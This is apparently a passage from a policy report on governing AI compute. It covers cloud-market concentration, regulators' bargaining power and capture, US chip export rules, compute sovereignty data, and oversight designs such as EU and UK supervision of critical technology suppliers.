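British central government departments must consider public cloud services before other options, but the same policy tells them to watch for lock-in, according to the CMA's *Appendix K*. The government has negotiated standard terms with six providers, all American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise). In 2022–23 public bodies spent £363 million on hosting through the government's main online marketplace, where they can buy without a competitive tender. Officials have since promoted a newer scheme that requires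 competition, but departments generally still prefer the marketplace.

Smaller providers complain that these arrangements favour the incumbents. Some also say the largest companies have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Even without favouritism, a government that runs its tax, health or police systems on a provider's cloud would also be harmed by a serious penalty against that provider. The departments most affected can lobby against the penalty from inside the government.

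The CMA says that technological sovereignty and the right level of national resilience involve trade-offs for ministers, rather than the CMA, to decide, though easier switching between providers would help with both.

### What a regulator can learn without the provider

Regulators also depend on information from the companies they regulate. Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to tell the CMA how many customers take up the new switching terms and what requests they receive from competitors. The CMA will use these reports to judge whether the companies' own measures are working.

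It can check them against evidence collected directly from customers and competitors, who know what they pay and what goes wrong when they try to leave. It can also punish concealment. In September 2026 it fined a construction firm and some of its staff for hiding evidence during an inspection, the first time it had penalised individuals for this.

A regulator of AI compute often could not rely on customers to report what a provider is doing. A cloud customer can report that a fee was too high, but no customer can see how many chips Google has given DeepMind. If Google stopped supplying that information, a regulator would have only rough outside estimates.

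The regulator needs expertise as well as data, and few people outside the largest companies have run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Hiring from those companies provides that expertise but also creates conflicts of interest. Doug Gurr, who chairs the CMA and once ran Amazon's British business, recused himself from the March decision on cloud services. Recusal would be harder for a small agency that recruited most of its engineers from five companies.

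### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail, according to *Life under sanctions*, an article from the news site Justice Info.

Who disconnected the account is still in dispute. According to the original AP report, reproduced in De Martin (2025), *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, court staff said Microsoft cancelled it. Microsoft did not comment at first. Its president, Brad Smith, later denied that it had ended or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft also asked a UK parliamentary committee to correct earlier evidence on the matter and maintains that the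 court itself decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

These accounts are partly compatible. Microsoft kept serving the court, and one official lost his account because of American sanctions. If the court did disconnect its own prosecutor, it may have done so to protect the rest of its service, which would also be a sign of dependence.

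The court reduced that dependence over the following months. To prepare for possible further sanctions, it had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), and had moved to openDesk, a German alternative.

On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. American companies and banks will have to stop dealing with the court after 180 days, in early April 2027, unless it meets American demands. One accompanying licence still permits services such as email, web hosting and video calls, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University interprets the licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's case for its own technology. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian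 judge sanctioned earlier, had already lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada, as well as access to Amazon and Google services.

In an interview in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". The court's experience matters for any future body that inspects AI compute, because such a body would have to inspect American data centers. If it kept its files with an American cloud provider, the government it was inspecting could order the provider to cut off its access.

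### An Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a government customer on its own initiative. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

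Microsoft said it had not read the customer's files and had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. Billing and usage records were enough to justify action, which is encouraging for governments that want providers to act as monitors. But Microsoft started the review only after journalists published the allegations.

The withdrawal may also have changed little. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data, up to 8,000 terabytes, within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. At five cents a gigabyte, the transfer would have cost about $400,000, a trivial sum for a military. A customer that can afford to move and has another provider willing to take it is much less dependent than its heavy use would suggest.

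### Penalties a regulator would not carry out

A threat is credible if the regulator would still want to carry it out after the violation. Closing a large cloud provider fails this test, because the hospitals, banks and ministries that use it would suffer at once. The provider knows this and discounts the threat accordingly:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the regulator acts × cost to the provider

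With invented but plausible numbers, the lighter punishment deters more:

| | Closing the service | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the regulator acts | 1% | 90% |
| Cost to the provider | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected penalty | $20 million | $180 million |

Regulators do impose fines, since a fine leaves the service running. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU has fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google a total of €890 million, according to The Business Times. But these fines are small. Apple's was about 0.14% of its yearly revenue, while the act allows up to 10%. A €500 million fine would not deter a violation worth more than that to the company, even if it were certain of being caught. Fines can also provoke a company's home government, and the act has already complicated trade talks with the United States.

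A conduct order tells a company to change what it does. In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and nobody lost access to search. Regulators can easily make credible threats to issue such orders, but they must constantly check compliance, often with the company's own data.

The CMA's dealings with the cloud companies show that the threat of a formal investigation can win concessions. While the CMA's Board was deciding whether to open one, Amazon and Microsoft offered better terms for customers who leave. But fewer than 1% of customers leave each year, so the offer costs the companies little unless it persuades many more to go. Microsoft made no comparable offer on its licensing terms, which affect its customers on rival clouds every day.

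Rules on AI compute allow narrower penalties than closing a cloud provider. Stopping one training run is expensive for its developer but doesn't disrupt essential services such as hospitals. A government can also block a provider's future chip purchases, as the November rule threatens to do, without cutting off existing customers. A threat to switch off a model is less credible if millions of businesses use it for daily work, because a regulator would hesitate to disrupt them, just as it would hesitate to close a cloud provider.

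### The critics and the case for scale

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has argued since 2023 that control of compute lets a few companies steer AI for their own benefit. It has called for separating these companies' cloud businesses from their AI development. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* accuses Amazon and Microsoft of using their dominance to lock in customers and extract money from European businesses and governments. Separation would remove one conflict of interest from monitoring but would not reduce customers' dependence on their cloud provider.

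Large providers reply that customers choose them for good reasons. The CMA agrees that larger providers have lower average costs, and customers told it that they value these providers' quality and innovation. Large providers can also afford better security, though the break-in at Microsoft shows that they don't always invest in it. The two leaders' sustained high returns suggest that they keep much of the savings from their lower costs.

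Some dependence can still be worth accepting. Suppose a ministry saves £10 million a year by using one large provider and would lose £200 million if that provider withdrew. The arrangement saves money on average as long as the chance of withdrawal is below 5% a year. The risk is probably lower than that for most European ministries. The ICC could not have assumed this after February 2025, and neither could an international inspectorate checking the provider's own data centers.

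## Bargaining power between governments and providers

Bargaining power is a party's ability to win a larger share of what an agreement is worth. Much of it comes from the party's outside option, which is what it gets if negotiations fail. A party that would suffer badly without a supplier therefore tends to get poor terms from it, even if the supplier never threatens to leave. A government with only one possible provider has a worse outside option than one with ten.

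### Splitting the difference

Suppose that a cloud provider's presence in a country is worth 100 points in total, counting its profits, the taxes it pays, the services its customers get and the records it could give a regulator. The provider and the state have to agree on how to share that value. In the simplest model, each side gets its outside option and they split whatever remains equally:

state's share = state's option + (100 − state's option − provider's option) ÷ 2

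| Situation | State's option | Provider's option | Left to split | State gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state can replace the provider | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| The state cannot replace it | 20 | 5 | 75 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| The state cannot replace it, but leaving would strand its investments | 20 | −40 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

If rival providers disappear, the state's share falls from 92.5 to 57.5. This loss might mean lower taxes, fewer inspections or less detailed records. The state recovers much of the loss if the provider has spent heavily on buildings and power lines that it can't move.

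Providers try to secure tax breaks, cheap electricity and legal guarantees before they build, because the state can reopen the terms once the data center is running. Economists call this pattern the obsolescing bargain. AI data centers may tie their owners to a location less than mines or oil fields do, because much of their cost is in the chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere.

A large market also helps the state. If a provider leaves a small country while chips are scarce, it can rent its chips to customers elsewhere. Its outside option might then be 40, and a state with an outside option of 20 would get only 40 points. A provider that left the European Union would have far more idle chips than other customers could quickly absorb, so its outside option would be much lower.

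The equal split is an assumption. In a rival economic model, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get from a deal anyway. The state then gets 90 points if it can replace the provider and 50 if it can't. Stranded investments add nothing unless the provider loses money during the talks. Concentration weakens the state in both models, but the advantage from sunk investment is less certain.

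### Warnings about lost investment

Companies often tell regulators that a new rule will drive investment away, as Amazon did about the EU's gatekeeper rules. The model suggests that such a warning is most credible when it concerns money the company has not yet spent. A company is unlikely to close data centers that already serve European customers over a duty to make switching providers easier, but it could build the next one on another continent.

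When a provider threatens to build elsewhere, a regulator can't easily tell whether it is bluffing, because only the provider knows its alternatives. The regulator can consider whether the provider would lose customers by building farther away and whether it has carried out similar threats before. Having several providers also helps, since one may take a site that another turns down.

Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that governments regulating a concentrated industry have to avoid pushing firms out of business or reducing the supply of a service people need. His main example is Western Union, which came to dominate the American telegraph. State and federal regulators tried to restore competition but mostly failed, and some of their measures strengthened the company. In 1883 a critic complained that sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States,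 while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England.

That price comparison supports competition less strongly than Frazier suggests, because the British customers who paid less were buying from a state monopoly. The British government had taken over the country's telegraphs in 1870. The example fits the bargaining model better than an argument for more firms, because the state owned the network and had no company to bargain with.

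### Whether a few firms lobby more effectively

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, which is then "operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Dickinson combines this with Mancur Olson's 1965 explanation of why small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

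Suppose a rule would cost cloud providers $500 million a year and benefit 300 million people by $2 each, or $600 million in total. The rule is worth having, but hardly anyone would put much effort into defending it for $2. If five equal providers share the cost, each would save $100 million by blocking the rule, so one of them would fund a $20 million campaign alone, even with a one-in-four chance of success. If 500 equal firms share the cost, each would save $1 million, so none would fund the campaign alone, and each would hope that others paid for it.

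Concentration makes lobbying easier to organise, and it can also reinforce itself. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm both the money and the motive to gain political power, which it can use to protect its market.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about a central AI regulator. Dickinson gives one reason, which is that agencies lack the staff and knowledge to regulate new technology alone and so turn to industry experts. A regulator that learns how data centers work from five companies may come to see the problems as those companies do.

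The evidence on AI consists mostly of opinion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, as a way companies shape policy, and thirteen named direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews show what the experts believe, but they can't show how policy would have differed without the companies' influence.

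Other groups also try to capture regulators. The 2025 framework paper lists schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among those whose interests AI threatens, and a central regulator would hear from all of them. The paper concludes that centralised government regulation is undesirable. Dickinson goes further and wants courts to apply general law instead of new statutes. That would do little to help inspect compute, since courts mostly act after someone has been harmed.

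### Why a few firms may be easier to bind

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies at once, a deal it could not have negotiated with hundreds of them. A small group of large firms can also watch one another, and each is more willing to accept a costly rule if it can see that its main rivals have accepted it too.

Large firms also have more to lose. Suppose a chip reseller could make $10 million by breaking a rule, with a 5% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the reseller has only $20 million in assets, its expected loss is at most $1 million, so breaking the rule is still profitable. A hyperscaler could pay the full $200 million, provided the regulator is willing to demand it. Criminal charges against managers are a better deterrent for small firms, and prosecutors have used them in the smuggling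 cases.

A large firm that expects to deal with the government for decades may give up a quick profit to protect its licences and contracts. But the same long relationship can bring the two sides too close. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western companies' work on AGI (AI that matches humans at most intellectual work). It argues that because a government has limited attention (it has only one president, for example), it would be more closely tied to a single project than to each of several. Fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

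Forethought's best guess is that such a merger would do more harm than good, but it considers the question very uncertain. Its argument concerns AI developers, but it also applies to compute providers. If a government comes to share a provider's interests, the bargaining model no longer describes their relationship well, because the two are no longer opposing parties and nobody represents the public.

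### Panopticons and chokepoints

Providers also have a home government, which can use them against other states. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join where others already are and large operators have lower costs. Companies usually build these hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own ends.

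A government with authority over a network hub can use it in two ways. With the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate, the government collects information that passes through the hub. With the "chokepoint effect", it cuts others off from the hub or penalises their use of it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a "bargaining advantage" over others in the network.

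Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs suitable laws and agencies, as well as a network hub, to gain power from a network. In finance, the United States and its allies could make the bank messaging service SWIFT hand over information and exclude Iranian banks. On the internet, American agencies collected enormous amounts of data from American companies, an advantage that a former director of the National Security Agency called "a home game for us", but the United States had no comparable power to make those companies cut off other countries. The European Union had legal authority over SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, but it lacked an agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office and could rarely use that authority alone.

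Companies were renting out AI chips long before the US Commerce Department treated that service as something it could license. WilmerHale reads the November 2026 rule as expanding the department's authority to services that non-American firms provide.

The Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips also uses American control of the chip supply to find out who uses foreign data centers. If a data center abroad won't identify its customers, its supplier must assume that it serves prohibited ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data center must then either disclose its customers or lose its supply of American chips. No other government can force that choice on foreign data centers at the same scale, although China similarly controls the supply of gallium.

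### The rule that sorted countries into three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office, was the most ambitious attempt to use this position. It limited access to advanced chips for most of the world, including many friendly countries.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
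| 2 | Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Almost none |

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, reports that the rule aimed to keep tier-two countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, which it defined as models trained with 10^26 operations. The cap of 49,901 H100s would not have guaranteed this, because that many chips running at 34% of peak speed could complete 10^26 operations in about 68 days if one party controlled them all and linked them well. A tier-two company that met strict security conditions could eventually have had up to about 320,000 H100s.

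To build freely abroad, an American provider had to keep at least half of its advanced chips in the United States and at least 75% in tier-one countries. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A hyperscaler with 2.3 million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed about 160,000 in one tier-two country, more than three times what that country could buy under its own cap.

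The cap would have worsened each tier-two government's outside option and given approved providers more bargaining power. Suppose a deal is worth 100 points, and the two sides split equally whatever exceeds their combined outside options. The government could get 60 points without a deal by having local companies buy their own chips, and the provider could get 5. If the cap cuts the government's option to 20, its share of the deal falls from 77.5 to 57.5, and the provider gains the difference.

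The providers disagreed about the rule, which suggests that they do not always lobby as a bloc. Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked it, while the research firm SemiAnalysis gave its report on the rule a title that included the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". A limit of 7% per country hurts a company with big plans in one country far more than one with sites spread across many.

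Harithas warned that tier-two countries would have options besides climbing into tier one or turning to China. They might build a modest supply chain of their own, good enough to give them some independence. They might also favour models that anyone can download, because the rule exempted those from its controls, and China produced the most of them. He expected "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" away from American control.

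Nobody could test this prediction, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

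The administration then traded access to chips for concessions instead of rationing it. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the United Arab Emirates had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, and calculates that such terms would double the price of the chips for other countries. That overstates the cost, because the buyer owns its American investment and can earn a return on it. In March 2026 officials were also discussing licences that would allow American inspectors to visit medium-sized foreign buyers in exchange for chips.

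The November 2026 rule restored some of the old unequal treatment. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten. An American company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies, Holland & Knight reports.

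### Which countries host compute and who owns it

Compute sovereignty is a country's control over the AI compute it relies on. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) studied it in *Compute North vs. Compute South* by counting cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centers that a cloud company sells as one location. They divided the world into countries whose cloud regions have chips suited to training advanced models, countries with chips suited only to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. They argued that states with AI compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI.

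*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures a country's control over AI compute by where the data centers are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. It covers nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe. Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI chips, in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any regions that had AI chips, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

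In this count, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted AI data centers that their own companies ran. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so even those European countries depended on an American designer.

A count of AI regions gives the same weight to a site with a few hundred chips as to one with a hundred thousand. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, or 20%, but it has received about 72% of the world's AI compute. The count also leaves out small local providers. It is more useful for identifying which countries have some compute than for estimating how much they have.

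*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the total value, and for 56% of the value among projects reported to involve AI. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, and confirmed domestic operators for only 11%. So even when a government pays for a data center on its own soil, a foreign government may have a legal claim over the company that runs it.

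They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach by law. About 54% is in the United States, and American companies operate about 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% estimate has several weaknesses. It uses Synergy's figures for all large data centers, not just those for AI. Public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, and 36% of the value in the dataset has no known operator. A rough alternative for AI compute starts from the 72% in the United States, assumes that the 10% in China is out of reach, and applies the 56% to the remaining 18%, giving about 82%. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation and the host government's reaction.

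Their data also show that many governments lack an alternative. American companies were the only known operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both, so their governments could ask an American and a Chinese company to bid against each other, although US chip rules might limit what the Chinese company could offer. Building a domestic alternative is also risky, since 12% of all projects in the dataset had run into serious trouble such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers.

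American companies now sell "sovereign" products that give foreign governments more local control over data and equipment. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, studied offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, thinks full independence is impractical and recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify their dependencies and spread them among several suppliers and partners. In the bargaining model, this would improve a government's outside option without requiring it to build everything itself.

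### Who would accept these firms as monitors

An agreement on AI compute could use cloud providers' records as evidence, since providers already know who uses their chips. But the United States could make American providers hand over records, or possibly withhold information, so China would have little reason to trust those records. The United States would likewise object to Alibaba's records, because Chinese law also lets the government demand companies' data. The two governments would need inspectors or equipment that both could check.

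Third countries would worry that if American companies reported on data centers in Malaysia or Norway, the United States would learn about local customers' business before the host government did. Europe faced this problem with SWIFT, whose American data center gave US officials access to records of European bank transfers after the attacks of September 2001. Around the end of 2009, SWIFT moved its storage of intra-European messages out of the United States. The United States then needed European consent to get them, which gave Europe the leverage to win a 2010 agreement that let the EU's police agency check each American request before SWIFT released any data.

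Countries with few or no chips also have bargaining power. They control land, electricity, ports and customs records, and some host enough compute to undermine an agreement by staying out of it. To enforce a ban on training runs of 10^26 operations, governments can leave only about 0.2% of the world's compute unmonitored, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Any country that hosts more than that could undermine the ban, so it has far more influence than its share of the world's chips would suggest. This advantage fades if chip suppliers refuse to sell to countries that don't sign, since old chips gradually lose their value.

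In return, such countries could demand guaranteed access to compute, seats on the inspecting body, copies of the evidence collected on their territory, and a promise that no one will cut them off while they comply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar trade, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries in the Compute Desert have the weakest position, because they have no chips to withhold and can offer little beyond the legitimacy of wide membership.

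Britain is trying to begin such negotiations. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

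None of those headings mentions chips, but independent checks would raise the question of who does them. Britain would be asking from a weak position, because Microsoft and Amazon together have 60 to 80% of its market for basic cloud infrastructure. The G20 is a useful forum for Britain because it includes the United States, China and the EU, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, which both face the new American licences. But its members usually decide by consensus, so any government that benefits from the present arrangement can block a change to it.

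### How using a chokepoint weakens it

Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs. When a powerful state exploits a hub, others start to look for ways around it. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. The ban appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and push for domestic ones.

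China is still far from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supplies as the United States. Export controls on memory and chipmaking machines slow China's efforts to replace the finished chips that are also under export controls.

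China has limited its purchases from Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the United States eased its export policy on the more powerful H200 from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. It was uncertain whether China wanted the chips, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

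A country that refuses chips it needs accepts a shortage now to get a better outside option later. The refusal guarantees customers for domestic chipmakers, which helps them improve. In the bargaining model, a state that raises its outside option from 20 to 50 increases its share from 57.5 to 72.5. For China, whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly its chips improve, and Epoch AI's projection for Huawei suggests a long wait.

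Farrell and Newman thought that allies could do more damage to American network power than rivals could, because allies either control important hubs or could build alternatives. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package covering AI, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running, ITPro reported.

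European companies report similar concerns. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 61% of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe said they would shift towards local cloud providers because of geopolitics, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The consultancy Accenture found that 62% of European organisations were looking for sovereign products. The British finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year gives some reason to doubt that companies will act on these intentions, though they could still put new projects with local providers while leaving old ones where they are.

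Replacing American cloud providers with local ones would weaken some forms of American control over compute more than others. A European provider that replaces an American one will probably still buy Nvidia chips, as Deutsche Telekom is doing for its sovereign AI cloud. The United States would then keep its control over the chip supply but lose much of the information that comes from operating the data center. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American law can reach 76% of computing capacity through the location and operators of data centers. That figure would fall to about 65% if American companies' share of data center value outside the United States fell by half, from 48% to 24%.

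## Ways to keep oversight simple and reduce its risks

Market concentration depends on how many companies own or supply compute, while monitoring concentration depends on how many organisations check those companies and hold the results. Either can be high without the other. For example, three governments could each inspect the same cloud provider, or one registry could list the chips of five hundred owners. The risks are greatest where one company runs the chips, keeps the only records of their use, and reports on itself.

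Several governments can monitor chip owners without much more paperwork if they share one registry. Suppose 40 chip owners have to report to six governments. If each owner reports to each government separately, there are 40 × 6 = 240 streams of reports, probably in several formats. With a shared registry there are 40 + 6 = 46, one from each owner and one to each government. The governments would then all rely on the registry, so they would want copies of it in different countries. Copies protect against loss and tampering, but if an owner submitted false figures, every copy would contain them.

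The designs below differ in how they affect coverage, dependence on any one supplier, bargaining power, and resilience (how well oversight survives when one part of it fails).

### Direct supervision of critical providers

Financial regulators used to oversee banks' technology suppliers mostly through the banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts the most important suppliers to banks, insurers and other financial firms under direct EU supervision. The firms must still manage their own technology risks.

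Three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, choose those suppliers together. Each financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected these registers and assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers that qualified could object before the final decision. These criteria measure dependence more than market share, so a fairly small supplier can qualify if banks can't do without it.

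In November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). That implies about 18,800 firms (3,383 ÷ 0.18), nearly a thousand times the number of suppliers on the list. About 29% of the incidents began with a failure at a supplier.

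The authorities can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. A supplier that obstructs them faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, according to the act's text on Springlex (2022). A supplier with a turnover of €100 billion a year would pay up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total. This penalty makes suppliers disclose information, but it does not force them to follow recommendations. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it, but this threat is hardly credible against Amazon.

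All 19 suppliers were under audit by late 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*. The telecoms company Orange had been under audit for a year and did not expect the result before February 2027. Its legal director for business services said the auditors had needed time to understand the company. Orange reported that it had cut about thirty points of concern to nine by improving its governance and record keeping. This is some evidence that supervision changes behaviour, though it relies on the company's own account.

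A year is too long for checking a 90-day training run. Audits like Orange's can establish whether a provider's monitoring systems are sound, but other methods would have to catch individual violations.

The cost to suppliers seems bearable. They began paying supervision fees in 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), and Orange set up a team of specialists and hired outside lawyers. A speaker from a large cloud provider, quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), called the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary" because the company had prepared for years. Smaller suppliers might find the change harder.

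Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". A Bank of England committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Three British regulators began overseeing companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The suppliers must submit yearly self-assessments (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026).

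Neither list includes a specialist AI developer. A committee of the British Parliament had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Marc Andries, who runs DORA oversight, told Reuters in December that AI companies were likely to qualify in future and interested in joining, but he gave no date, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. For now, the EU authorities influence AI developers indirectly, through their customers. In July 2026 they set out how banks should manage the risks of the most advanced models, and the banks pass those demands on to developers in their contracts, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains.

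Governments could copy this method for compute. AI developers and other large users would register their rental contracts, and a regulator would use the registers to pick the providers that need supervision. A short list would be enough because so few companies own most AI compute.

The existing regimes would still reveal almost nothing about AI training, because they have a different purpose. British oversight "is limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Supervisors ask whether a bank's cloud service will keep running, and would need a new legal mandate to ask what the provider's other customers compute.

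Foreign ownership is another problem. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubted how far the EU's list of critical suppliers would reach into American companies. Banks may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. The subsidiary gives regulators a company to fine, but not access to a data center in the United States.

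Official supervision could also make customers complacent. To prevent this, both regimes leave banks responsible for their own suppliers. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European Central Bank plans to check whether banks could restore critical functions if a cloud provider stopped serving them.

### Independent checks on different evidence

A supervisor who relies on a provider's own files sees only what the provider chose to record. Checking those files against other parties' records makes deception harder, because all the records would have to be faked consistently. A chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, an electricity company knows how much power a site draws, and a customer knows what it rented. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification apply the same principle to an international agreement.

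DORA identifies critical suppliers using registers that come from their customers. In the Megaspeed case, customs records and Nvidia's own count together raised a question that neither would have raised alone.

How much extra evidence helps depends on how a regulator combines it. Suppose each of three independent sources reveals a violation 60% of the time and wrongly flags an honest site 2% of the time. Applied to Synergy's 1,360 hyperscaler data centers, these rules would give:

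| When the regulator investigates | Violations caught | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only source raises a flag | 60% | 27 |
| Any of three sources raises a flag | 94% | 80 |
| At least two of three sources raise a flag | 65% | 2 |

A sensible regulator would use both lower rows, perhaps sending a written question after one flag and inspectors after two flags.

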